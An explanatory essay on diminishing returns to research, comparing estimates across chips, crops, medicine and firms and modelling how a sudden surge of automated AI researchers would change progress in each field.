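# Returns to research effort across fields, and how automated research would redistribute progress

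## What does it mean to say that research has diminishing returns?

Research turns effort (people's time, equipment, money) into progress, such as denser computer chips, larger harvests, longer lives or new theorems. The return to research effort is the progress a field gets for a given amount of effort, and it diminishes when each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. Economists took up the subject mainly to explain why economies grow. It also helps us predict whether chips, crops, cancer treatment and mathematics would all speed up equally if a million tireless AI researchers, each as good as a trained scientist, became available tomorrow.

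Almost certainly they would not, and many of the reasons fit into one short equation, the idea production function, which links two quantities, A and S. A is the level a field has reached, such as transistors per chip or bushels per acre. For a whole economy, A is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and the usual proxy for technology. S is research effort. A headcount would leave out equipment and treat all researchers as equals, so *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides a field's research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. A field that spends $500 million a year when such a worker earns $100,000 then has 5,000 "effective researchers", even if some of the money bought equipment. AI labour also counts towards S, once a rule converts computing power into researcher-equivalents.

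### The case for constant returns, and what went wrong with it

In its simplest form the equation is:

growth rate of A = α · S

Here α is research productivity, the percentage growth that one researcher produces in a year. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model both have this form and hold α constant. A fixed number of researchers then keeps technology growing by the same percentage every year, and permanently increasing that number by half permanently raises the growth rate by half. The left-hand side is a percentage because Romer argued that an engineer working today can use everything engineers learned over the past century, so the same work adds more in absolute terms. *Draft for comment: Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay for the site Roots of Progress, quotes Romer's remark that exponential growth was "more like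 an assumption than a result of the model".

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the assumption does not fit history. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987. With constant research productivity, growth should have sped up about fivefold. But Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts growth in American output per head at 1.95% a year between 1950 and 1994, compared with 1.75% between 1870 and 1929. Bloom and colleagues found that, since the 1930s, American research effort had risen by a factor of 23 while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall, and the rest reflects added research effort that did not increase growth.

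Defenders of constant productivity could reasonably reply that a growing economy keeps adding products, so the extra researchers may have spread out over more product lines, with the number working on each line and what each of them achieves staying the same. National totals can't test this explanation, so Bloom and colleagues measured single products, and mostly found that research productivity had fallen.

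### Too many people at once, or too little left to find

The version of the equation that most later work uses adds two exponents:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The parallelisation exponent, λ, accounts for crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's experiments and race for the same result, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the staff multiplies the rate by about 1.7, and a hundredfold increase in staff multiplies it by only about 32.

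The difficulty exponent, β, measures depletion, or "fishing out". If β is 0, the field never gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same staff can produce, so they add the same absolute amount every year. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink. (Some papers use φ, which equals 1 − β.) One reason for depletion is that people tend to find the easy ideas first, which leaves the harder ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples from AI research: developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and amount of data, so those gains are used up. Another reason is the burden of knowledge. As a field advances, newcomers have to learn more before they can add anything.

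Crowding and depletion are easy to confuse because both appear in the statistics as less progress per researcher, but they respond to different remedies. Crowding depends on how many people are working now, so it goes away if the work is done more slowly. Slowing down doesn't reverse depletion, which depends on how far the field has already come.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) rearranges the equation to make this exact. Over any period, the increase in A^β is proportional to the sum of S^λ over the years. If λ is 0.75, a hundred people working for ten years raise A^β by about 1.8 times as much as a thousand people working for one year, though both groups put in a thousand researcher-years. The difference comes entirely from λ, because how depleted the field is depends on the level of A, not on the size of the team that reached it.

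Nobody knows the value of λ with much confidence. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 and check their results at 0.75. They reason that dividing research spending by wages already gives less weight to weaker late recruits, and that a gradual expansion probably causes less crowding than a sudden one. They also note that the economist Michael Kremer considered values above 1, on the grounds that researchers help each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses 0.75 but cites a reason to expect a higher value for AI. According to work by Ekerdt and Wu, around half of what looks like crowding is really a fall in average ability, since the most able people go into research first. AI would avoid that fall because the ten-thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. However, copies of one model may tend to have the same ideas, in which case they would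 duplicate each other's work more than people do.

### Why steady growth needs growing effort

Suppose a field grows at a constant percentage rate. The right-hand side of the equation must then be constant too, so whatever A^(−β) takes away each year, S^λ has to put back. In growth rates, λ times the growth of S must equal β times the growth of A, or:

growth of A = λ × growth of S / β

For the whole economy, MacAskill and Moorhouse use effort growth of 4% a year, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Technology then grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Each year, the 4% rise in effort would produce about 3% more progress after crowding, but the 1.25% rise in technology makes further progress about 3% harder. These effects cancel, so technology grows by 1.25% again the next year.

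If the research staff instead stays the same size, progress continues but slows, because nothing offsets the growing difficulty. With the same numbers as before, the growth rate halves to about 0.6% after 33 years and falls to a third of its starting value after 67.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out three possible outcomes when research effort stays fixed. Growth fades if β is above zero, holds steady if β is exactly zero, which is Romer's case, and accelerates if β is below zero. The evidence the paper cites on traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, clearly puts β above zero.

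Falling research productivity is compatible with exponential growth, and the two have gone together for most of a century. But research effort has to keep increasing to sustain that growth. At the rate Bloom and colleagues measure for the American economy, it has to double about every 13 years to keep the growth rate constant. In Jones's 1995 model, the long-run growth rate therefore depends on population growth, which ultimately determines how fast the number of researchers can grow.

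The steady-growth condition also explains why λ and β are so hard to separate in data. A long stretch of steady growth reveals only their ratio. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for the economy, as MacAskill and Moorhouse report it, is 3.1 if λ is 1 and 2.4 if λ is 0.75, and the ratio λ/β is a little over 0.3 in both cases. Which pair of values is right hardly matters for predicting another stretch of slow, steady growth, but it matters a good deal for predicting the effect of a sudden, large increase in AI researchers, because crowding reduces returns immediately, while depletion reduces them only as progress accumulates.

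Research effort, S, can be hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light among their cases but could not assemble a single series for the research behind it, because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper. Erdil and colleagues have the same problem with chess programs, where the relevant effort might be that of the few people who work on the leading engines or of everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. They add that any proposed measure of effort should at least explain progress better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0), and that often no measure does.

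### What counts as the same amount of progress?

The discussion so far measures progress as percentage growth, so going from a thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand counts as much as going from a billion to two billion. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convenience. They define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth, and they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title for their paper.

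The definition can seem perverse. The Roots of Progress essay imagines a firm with five salespeople who each close $1 million of sales a year. The next year it has ten, still closing $1 million each. Dividing the growth rate of sales by the size of the team would imply that productivity had halved, even though each person sold as much as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the 2017 paper, makes the same objection and asks why this measure should be the benchmark for "harder". The best answer is that it tests whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. On the evidence, they can't, but that doesn't mean today's scientists are achieving less than their predecessors did in any everyday sense.

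This problem affects comparisons between fields. Life expectancy in the United States has tended to rise linearly, by about 1.8 years a decade, which is steady progress in years but slowing progress in percentage terms. Bloom and colleagues therefore measure medical research by years of life saved and give no β for it, since the value would depend on the choice of unit. As a rule of thumb, Erdil and colleagues suggest using whichever version of the measure (the quantity itself, its logarithm or its exponential) should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. This helps little in mathematics, where counting theorems gives a routine lemma the same weight as a proof that opens up a new subject.

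Two measures of the same technology can both grow exponentially and still give different values of β. Chip density, for example, can be measured as components per unit of area or per unit of length. The count per length is the square root of the count per area, so it grows about half as fast, and the same history of research gives it a β twice as large. More generally, Tadepalli points out that the level of technology has no natural units, so the data determine exponents such as β only up to a common scale. A higher β in one field than in another may therefore reflect the choice of measures as much as differences in the science.

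A safer way to compare fields is to convert each gain into years of customary progress, meaning the time the field would have needed to make that gain at its past rate. Chipmakers doubled transistor counts about every two years for decades, so a doubling is worth about two years. A gain of 0.36 years in life expectancy is also worth about two years. This puts chips and medicine on one scale, but it doesn't show which of the two gains people should prefer.

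### What changes when effort can be bought as computing power

Until recently, the growth of S depended on how fast societies could train people. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year. They get the second figure by multiplying a factor of 10 from larger training runs and better algorithms by a factor of 2.5 from more computing power to run the finished models. With their numbers, the steady-growth condition implies that tenfold faster progress across the economy would require effort to grow by 40% a year. No university system could supply that for long, but it is slow compared with the recent growth of AI.

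The 25-fold figure is questionable because it assumes that a model trained with ten times the effective computing power is ten times as good a researcher. In the same paper's conservative scenario, AI effort grows only fivefold a year. Tadepalli has a more basic objection. Because S adds all researchers into a single number, the equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the researcher who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which he finds implausible. He argues that more efficient software is like having more AI researchers, but only for tasks that AI can already do. Cunningham and colleagues also separate the computing power that runs AI researchers from the computing power that runs their experiments, and a shortage of either could slow the research.

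Computing power can also switch between fields much faster than people can. A plant breeder would need years to become a chip designer, but a data centre can run AI plant breeders in the morning and AI chip designers in the afternoon, provided the model is good at both. Where research effort goes then depends much less on what people trained in and much more on what the owners of the computers decide.

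Their decision would have very uneven effects even if every field had the same λ and β. Adding the million AI researchers to a field with 10,000 effective researchers would raise its effort about a hundredfold and, with λ at 0.75, initially make progress about 32 times faster. Adding them to a field that already has a million would make progress 1.7 times faster. These figures hold only if AI can do all the work in a field, and in many fields it cannot. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can make much progress through reasoning and simulation, and smaller gains in drug development and high-energy physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

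## How much do returns differ from field to field?

Published estimates of β range from about 0.2 for computer chips to about 7 for corn. Taken literally, these numbers imply that each doubling of the transistors on a chip raises the research effort needed for the next doubling by about 15%, while each doubling of corn yields raises it nearly 150-fold.

Both estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, counts among the most influential recent papers on the economics of innovation. Comparisons between fields rely heavily on this paper because it applies one method to many fields. Bloom and colleagues could use only fields with good records of both progress and the research effort behind it. They also considered the internal combustion engine, the speed of air travel, solar panels and the price of sequencing a human genome, but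 found no usable measure of effort for any.

### What counted as progress, and what counted as effort

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips by the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971 (35% a year, compounded continuously). To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divided by the average income of men with at least four years of college. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, which also do other research, they used the semiconductor share of each company's patents to estimate how much spending to count. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while progress stayed at 35% a year, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. This calculation assumes that progress was steady, and any recent slowdown in Moore's law would make the fall steeper.

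The paper measures progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat as the five-year growth rate of average yields per acre on American farms, after smoothing out the effects of bad weather. It uses yield per acre rather than output per farmer because output per farmer depends heavily on tractors and satellite guidance. It counts effort in two ways. Version 1 covers public and private research on seeds, from cross-breeding to genetic modification, and version 2 adds research on herbicides and pesticides. Between 1969 and 2009, effort on corn rose 23-fold in version 1 but only 5.3-fold in version 2.

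The crop data are also incomplete. In *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) say they had data on how private seed research was divided among the crops for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and interpolated the rest. They had no direct figures for private spending on crop protection by crop, so they averaged three related measures.

For new drugs, progress is the number of new molecular entities (compounds that are not variants of an existing drug) that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Effort is the research spending that drug companies report to their industry association, and it grew by 6% a year from 1970. Approvals per effective researcher had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but a partial recovery reduced the overall fall to fivefold by 2014. This count weights every approved drug equally, although only two or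 three of each year's approvals succeed commercially.

For cancer and heart disease, progress is the years of life saved by falling death rates:

years saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × remaining life expectancy × percentage fall in its death rate

Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths among people who have 20 years left on average, and its death rate drops by 1%. The gain is 0.25 × 20 × 0.01 = 0.05 years of life per person, or 50 years per thousand people. Spending by disease was hard to obtain, so Bloom and colleagues counted the papers on each disease in the PubMed database and, separately, those reporting clinical trials. Paper counts are a weaker measure of effort than spending, because a paper is partly a product of research and scientists may now divide the same work among more papers.

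For listed companies, Bloom and colleagues measure progress as the growth of a firm's sales, stock-market value, workforce or sales per employee over a decade, and effort as the firm's own research spending. They started with 15,128 firms and dropped any decade in which a firm shrank, because their equation doesn't allow negative research productivity. When progress was measured by sales, 469 firms had three decades of usable data. Companies often list after a burst of growth, so part of the measured fall in research productivity may reflect firms ageing.

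The table gives the results that Bloom and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Earlier versions differ slightly. Their 2018 slides, for example, give a yearly fall of 5.3% and a β of 3.4 for the whole economy. The half-life is the number of years research productivity takes to halve, and every β assumes that λ is 1.

| Field and measure | Yearly change in research productivity | Half-life (years) | β |
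|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | −5.1% | 14 | 3.1 |
| Chips, transistor count | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chips, total factor productivity | −5.6% | 12 | 0.4 |
| Agriculture, US research | −3.7% | 19 | 2.2 |
| Agriculture, global research | −5.5% | 13 | 3.3 |
| Corn, version 1 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, version 2 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, version 1 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, version 2 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
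| Cotton, version 1 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, version 2 | +1.3% | rising | −0.9 |
| Wheat, version 1 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Wheat, version 2 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| New drugs | −3.5% | 20 | none |
| All cancers, papers | −0.6% | 116 | none |
| All cancers, trials | −5.1% | 14 | none |
| Breast cancer, papers | −6.8% | 10 | none |
| Breast cancer, trials | −10.1% | 7 | none |
| Heart disease, papers | −3.7% | 19 | none |
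| Heart disease, trials | −7.2% | 10 | none |
| Listed firms, sales | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, market value | −9.2% | 8 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, employment | −14.5% | 5 | 1.8 |
| Listed firms, sales per employee | −4.5% | 15 | 1.1 |

Research productivity improved in only one row, cotton version 2, where effort rose just 1.7-fold in forty years. A negative β would mean cotton gets easier to improve as yields rise. But version 1 gives the opposite result for the same crop and yields, so it is probably better to treat cotton's β as unknown.

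Trends in research productivity also vary a good deal between firms. Among the 469 firms with three decades of sales data, about 12% became more productive at research. Census records, which include private and smaller companies, show a milder decline among manufacturers than the stock-market data do. Bloom and colleagues estimate the decline in the census data at 7.8% a year, or 6% if they measure research effort by the number of scientists instead of spending.

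### Why chip research lost productivity so fast

Chips look like a contradiction. Research productivity fell faster there than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest β of any field in the table apart from the doubtful cotton figure. The explanation is that research productivity equals α · A^(−β), so:

yearly fall in research productivity = β × growth rate of A

Research productivity falls by about 7% a year for chips (0.2 × 35%) and 5% a year for the whole economy (3.1 × 1.6%). Each percentage point of progress makes chip research only slightly harder, but chips have progressed by many more percentage points.

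Research productivity in chipmaking fell so steeply because research effort grew so fast. When a field grows steadily and λ is 1, research productivity falls at exactly the rate at which effort grows, whatever β is. A steep fall is therefore mostly evidence of rapid hiring. If chipmakers had expanded research by only 2% a year, research productivity would have fallen by only 2% a year. That sounds much healthier, but transistor counts would have grown by about 10% a year instead of 35%.

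β determines how much progress the hiring produces. Raising effort by 6.8% a year sustained 35% growth in chips, but with the economy's β of 3.1 it would sustain only 2.2%. Bloom and colleagues suggest that chip research expanded so much because information technology is useful throughout the economy.

The low β comes partly from counting transistors, since their number grows much faster than the benefit to people who buy computers. Measuring progress by the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity instead doubles β to 0.4, which is still far below the figures for the whole economy and for agriculture.

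*Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2011) also traces most of the long-run variation in industries' productivity growth and research intensity to differences in how they produce knowledge, including how quickly returns diminish. The paper reaches this conclusion using a growth model in which industries can also differ in consumer demand and in how they make goods.

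### How different are the fields really?

The range of β exaggerates how much fields differ in how quickly they get harder over time. β measures how much harder a field gets with each percentage point of progress, and at past rates a percentage point took about ten days in chips and about nine months in corn.

The gap between fields nearly disappears if we measure progress in customary years instead. One customary year of progress raises the effort needed for the next by β times the field's usual growth rate. This product is the yearly fall in the table, and it is about 7% in chips, 5% in the whole economy, and 6% or 10% in corn, depending on the version. By this measure, the effort needed rises at most about one and a half times as fast in corn as in chips, even though corn's β is 20 to 35 times as high.

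This comparison also avoids the problem that β depends on the choice of unit. A change of unit that doubles β also halves the growth rate, so their product stays the same.

The yearly fall has its own drawback, though, because past funding determines how much progress a field makes in a typical year. Budgets for chip research grew fast, so a typical year of chip progress is a very large step, and it uses up more of the remaining opportunities than a smaller step would. β is the right measure for finding which field gains the most percentage growth from a given increase in effort. The yearly fall is more useful for estimating how many years of its usual progress a field could fit into one.

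### Medicine improved before it declined

According to Bloom and colleagues, productivity in cancer research, measured as years of life saved per unit of research, rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. The small average decline for all cancers in the table, 0.6% a year with effort measured in papers, therefore combines the earlier rise and the later fall.

An idea production function with a single positive β can't produce this pattern, because it implies that research productivity falls from the start. Perhaps a young field first has to build its tools and basic understanding, and only later runs short of easy gains. If so, estimates from mature fields such as corn breeding would be too pessimistic about new ones. But the data may be misleading, because some of the lives saved in the early 1980s were probably due more to research from decades earlier than to the papers of the time,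 and death rates also depend on habits such as smoking.

Medicine has no β because the value would depend on the unit chosen for progress. Medicine can be compared with the other fields only by the yearly fall in research productivity, which depends heavily on what counts as effort. For all cancers, the fall is about eight times as large when effort is measured by clinical trials rather than papers. We can't tell from these figures whether returns diminish faster in medicine than in chips.

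### Would a different definition of progress reverse the results?

The most detailed critique of the paper is Guzey, Rischel and colleagues' *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. One of its main complaints is that Bloom and colleagues change what they mean by an idea from one field to the next. An idea adds a fixed percentage to the level already reached in chips and crops, but a fixed amount of life in medicine.

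The choice of how to define research productivity can reverse a result. Chipmakers added more than a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. If an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold over those years instead of falling 18-fold. For medicine, Guzey and colleagues argue that each extra year of life should be harder to gain than the one before, because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. Under a definition that allows for this, research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006 instead of falling.

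They also argue that Bloom and colleagues chose definitions that make the flow of ideas look steady. If the flow is steady by definition, any growth in the number of researchers will appear as falling research productivity, whatever the field has achieved.

Growth in crop yields can also be measured in percentages or absolute amounts. In an example from an essay published by the OECD, yield growth slows from 1.5% to 1.0% a year although the absolute gains stay constant. But if corn yields rose in a straight line, as Guzey and colleagues say they did, the bushels gained per researcher still fell about 23-fold in version 1 and fivefold in version 2, because research effort grew by that much. Chips come out ahead of corn on either measure, so that comparison is fairly safe, but comparisons with medicine are much less so.

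Bloom and colleagues defend their measures by arguing that research effort typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so research productivity could have stayed constant only if a better measure of progress showed growth rates doubling just as fast. Nobody observes anything like that. This is a good answer to the charge that they measured growth inaccurately, but a weaker one to Guzey and colleagues, who question whether percentage growth is the right thing to measure.

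### Is total factor productivity a measure of ideas?

Guzey and colleagues go further and say that economists should never use total factor productivity to measure innovation, because it changes for many reasons besides new ideas. For instance, productivity rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones, even if nobody has invented anything. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged this problem themselves but argued that reasonable corrections would not change their basic conclusion about the economy.

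That reply works better for the yearly fall than for β. If technology really grew twice as fast as measured throughout the period, research productivity would still have fallen by 5.1% a year, since doubling every year's growth does not affect the trend. But β, the yearly fall divided by the growth rate, would drop from 3.1 to about 1.5. The economy's β is therefore much less certain than the yearly fall, and the same is true for agriculture as a whole and for the second chip measure. The transistor and crop-yield estimates do not use total factor productivity, so the objection does not apply to them.

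A related criticism is that we can learn little about the economy from single fields. Guzey and colleagues quote an interview in which Bloom says it is "pretty obvious that individual areas are going to slow down", and that what matters is whether enough new fields replace them. But we do need to study single fields to predict what extra research would achieve in a particular field. However, researchers who run into diminishing returns in one field can move to another or start a new one.

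### Which firms, which wages and which years?

Some objections concern the data rather than the definitions. The science blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends heavily on which companies are included. On Intel's spending alone, research productivity fell 347-fold, so perhaps Intel became worse at research and the science did not get harder. But Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this series mostly reflects its growth from a start-up into a giant. The alternative series that cover the whole industry show a fall of between 8-fold and 26-fold. These imply a β between 0.14 and 0.22, which barely affects the comparison with other fields.

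The estimates are more sensitive to wages. The average graduate may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, pay for equally able graduates rose faster than the data show, and research effort grew more slowly. Bloom and colleagues tested the effect by adding 1% a year to wage growth. The β for the whole economy fell from 3.1 to 2.5, the higher corn estimate fell from 7.2 to 6.4, and chips stayed at 0.2. Some estimates moved by as much as 30%, so small differences in β between fields mean little, but the large gap between chips and most crops remains.

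The delay between research and its effects makes returns especially hard to measure in agriculture. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object to dividing one year's growth by the same year's number of researchers, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and gradually loses its value. Bloom and colleagues allow a five-year delay in some of their calculations. If effort had grown at a constant rate, a longer delay would raise measured research productivity by the same proportion in every year, so it would have little effect on the yearly rate of decline.

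The loss of value may matter more. Pests and crop diseases adapt, so plant breeders need some research just to maintain yields. Chip designers don't, since an old design still works after someone invents a new one. The high β of crops may therefore partly reflect the research needed to preserve past gains. A temporary surge of research would then produce less lasting progress in crops than in chips, even if the two fields had the same β.

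All these estimates are also observational, so they don't directly show how much progress an extra hundred million dollars would have produced in any of these fields. They measure how much progress accompanied rising effort, but effort often rises because a field looks promising, and discoveries in other fields contribute to the progress. For example, if better chips came largely from advances in materials science, the low β for chips partly reflects those advances as well as the work of chip researchers.

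### Perhaps invention hasn't become harder

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort and co-authors separate how many inventions research produces from how much growth those inventions produce. They linked US patents to Census records of American businesses, which include the small and private firms missing from stock-market data. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell among listed firms, in line with the older literature, but rose for all firms combined between 1977 and 2017.

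Citations from outside the firm and counts of breakthrough patents show similar increases, even among listed firms, which is evidence against the objection that firms now patent more trivial inventions. This suggests that the economy's falling research productivity arises largely after the invention stage, when firms turn inventions into output. The evidence is not decisive, since many ideas never become patents and companies sometimes patent mainly to block competitors.

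If the finding is right, it affects some fields' estimates more than others. A transistor count comes close to measuring the invention itself, but crop yields also depend on what farmers plant and how they manage their land, and a firm's sales also depend on its marketing and competitors. For yields and sales, β combines the difficulty of inventing with the difficulty of putting inventions to use. Automated researchers could produce many more inventions without making them easier to put to use, so progress might speed up less than the number of inventions would suggest.

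The available estimates may also cover present-day innovation poorly. Manufacturing firms' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s. The most detailed estimates of β are for a manufactured product and four crops, so they leave out most of the industries where American firms now make breakthroughs.

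## What would a sudden surge of research effort achieve?

In the fields measured so far, research effort typically grew by a few per cent a year. Automation might raise it tenfold or more within months. Progress would speed up at once, but only temporarily, because a faster-moving field also uses up its easy ideas faster. A more useful measure of the surge is therefore how far the field gets before it slows down again.

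### Ten times the effort for ten years

Take a field that is growing at a rate g, multiply its research effort by k overnight, and hold it at that level. Assume for now that λ is 1, so there is no crowding. If we set the starting level of A to 1, the idea production function becomes:

growth rate of A = k · g · A^(−β)

After T years, A has grown by this factor:

A = (1 + β · k · g · T)^(1/β)

Dividing the logarithm of this factor by g converts it into years of customary progress. If d stands for β · g, the yearly fall in research productivity, the result is:

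years of customary progress = ln(1 + d · k · T) / d

When λ is 1, only the total amount of research effort matters, not its timing. Ten times today's effort for ten years adds up to 100 years of effort at today's level. Effort in chip research has typically grown by 6.8% a year, and at that pace the industry would put in the same total in about 30 years. The surge therefore produces about 30 years of progress, ten of which would have happened anyway.

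The table applies the formula to the rates Bloom and colleagues measured. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the new researchers can do all the work and that past returns continue.

| Field | d | Years gained, λ = 1 | Years gained, λ = 0.75 | Gain in the field's own units, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 35 | 30 | 1.8-fold |
| Corn, version 2 | 6.2% | 32 | 28 | 1.5-fold |
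| Chips, transistor count | 6.8% | 30 | 27 | 39,000-fold |
| Corn, version 1 | 9.9% | 24 | 22 | 1.4-fold |

The ranking of fields depends on how progress is measured. If each field's progress is measured in its own units, chips beat everything else by a factor of more than 20,000. If it is measured in customary years, chips rank slightly behind the economy as a whole, and whether they beat corn depends on whether pesticide research counts as corn research. Whichever measure is used, a 40% rise in corn yields could easily matter more to people than the last thousandfold increase in transistors.

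The formula depends on d but not β, so it also applies to medicine. Cancer research would gain about 35 years if effort is measured by clinical trials and about 78 if it is measured by papers. That range is too wide to rank medicine among the other fields.

Most of the gain comes early. With ten times the staff, chip research would start at ten times its usual speed but slow to 1.3 times by the tenth year. Corn breeding, on the version 1 figures, would fall below its old speed after about nine years with the same increase. Once a surge is large, each further doubling of effort adds about as many years of progress as research productivity takes to halve, which is 10 years for chips, 14 for the economy and 7 for corn. A hundredfold surge in chip research would therefore produce about 62 years of progress in a decade, only twice as much as a tenfold surge.

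Crowding slows progress at first but has surprisingly little effect on the total over ten years. With λ at 0.75, ten times the staff makes research only 5.6 times as fast, and the first year of the chip surge brings five years of progress instead of nearly eight. But a field that moves more slowly also depletes its opportunities more slowly. And if crowding caused part of the past fall in research productivity, depletion caused less of it. For a field that has grown steadily, this lowers d by a quarter, and I have used the lower value in the table's fourth column.

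### How many researchers can work at once?

Those figures are based on a constant λ, which is a reasonable assumption for a tenfold surge but gives absurd results for very large ones. With λ at 0.75, a millionfold increase in effort would initially make progress about 32,000 times faster, so chipmakers would make a year's progress in 17 minutes.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that any field has a limit on how much effort it can use at once. He imagines a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and probably repeat this several times. Better tools would raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator of the production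 line would let engineers run many of the tests at the same time.

Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them. If so, past data come from periods when the ceiling hardly mattered, and a λ estimated from those data provides no information about where the ceiling is.

AI researchers might start with a much higher ceiling than people. A new copy of a model begins with the same knowledge as the other copies, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

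The ceiling probably varies widely between fields. A plant breeder has to wait for one generation to grow before crossing it with another, while a mathematician can try a thousand approaches to a proof at once. The corn figures in the table are therefore probably too optimistic, even if AI could do everything a plant breeder does.

### Searching for the best of many draws

The formula also assumes that depletion will continue as it has in the past. Whether this assumption holds depends on why research gets harder, and economists have several theories.

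The simplest model, from Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), has researchers draw new techniques at random, and a draw is useful only if it beats the best technique so far. After 99 draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is 1 in 100. After 999 draws, it is 1 in 1,000. Records get rarer even though researchers are as good as ever and the supply of ideas has not been depleted.

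How much each record adds depends on how common extremely good techniques are, or the tail of the distribution. With a Pareto tail, where outstanding draws are rare but can be far better than the rest, the best of N draws grows as a power of N. A hundredfold increase in draws might make the best technique 10 or 100 times better, depending on the exponent. This case matches the surge formula. With an exponential tail, where outstanding draws are much rarer, the best of N grows only as ln N, so increasing the draws from a million to a hundred million improves the best technique by about a third.

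The number of years of normal progress that a surge brings does not depend on the type of tail. If a field's searching has normally grown by 5% a year, a surge that multiplies its total number of draws by eight advances the field by the 42 years it would otherwise have needed to reach that total. The tail determines only how much progress each of those years brings. In chips, a year brings a constant percentage improvement, as a Pareto tail implies, while in life expectancy it adds a roughly constant amount, as an exponential tail implies.

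The formula fails if the distribution's tail changes shape further out. Past data cover only the part that researchers have already searched, and some searches eventually reach a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, so further research can at most double its efficiency.

How much this matters depends on the size of the surge. The tenfold surge in chip research moves the industry as far along its historical curve as an eightfold rise in effort would have. That is a smaller rise than the 18-fold one between 1971 and 2014 on which the estimate is based. A millionfold surge goes far beyond anything in the data.

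### Logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found a similar law in the history of science. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), he observed that the number of first-rate discoveries rises linearly while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially, and inferred that discoveries increase with the logarithm of resources.

Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, derived the same law from theory before he knew of Rescher's work. He imagines a field with many unrelated problems, some of them thousands of times as expensive to solve as others. Researchers tend to solve the cheap ones first. If there are about as many problems that cost between $1 million and $10 million as there are between $10 million and $100 million, and so on, then every tenfold increase in resources solves about the same number of additional problems.

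In his example from medicine, resources for medical research grow by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3% increase in total resources then adds 0.6 months of healthy life. A doubling adds about 14 months, and so does the next doubling, although it takes twice as many additional resources.

Cotton-Barratt also uses the law to explain why chips have improved exponentially while drug approvals have not. He suggests that researchers in both industries make breakthroughs at a steady rate as their resources grow exponentially. But breakthroughs in chipmaking multiply each other, so two that would each halve the cost of a chip together cut it to a quarter, whereas each new drug adds only one to the number of approvals.

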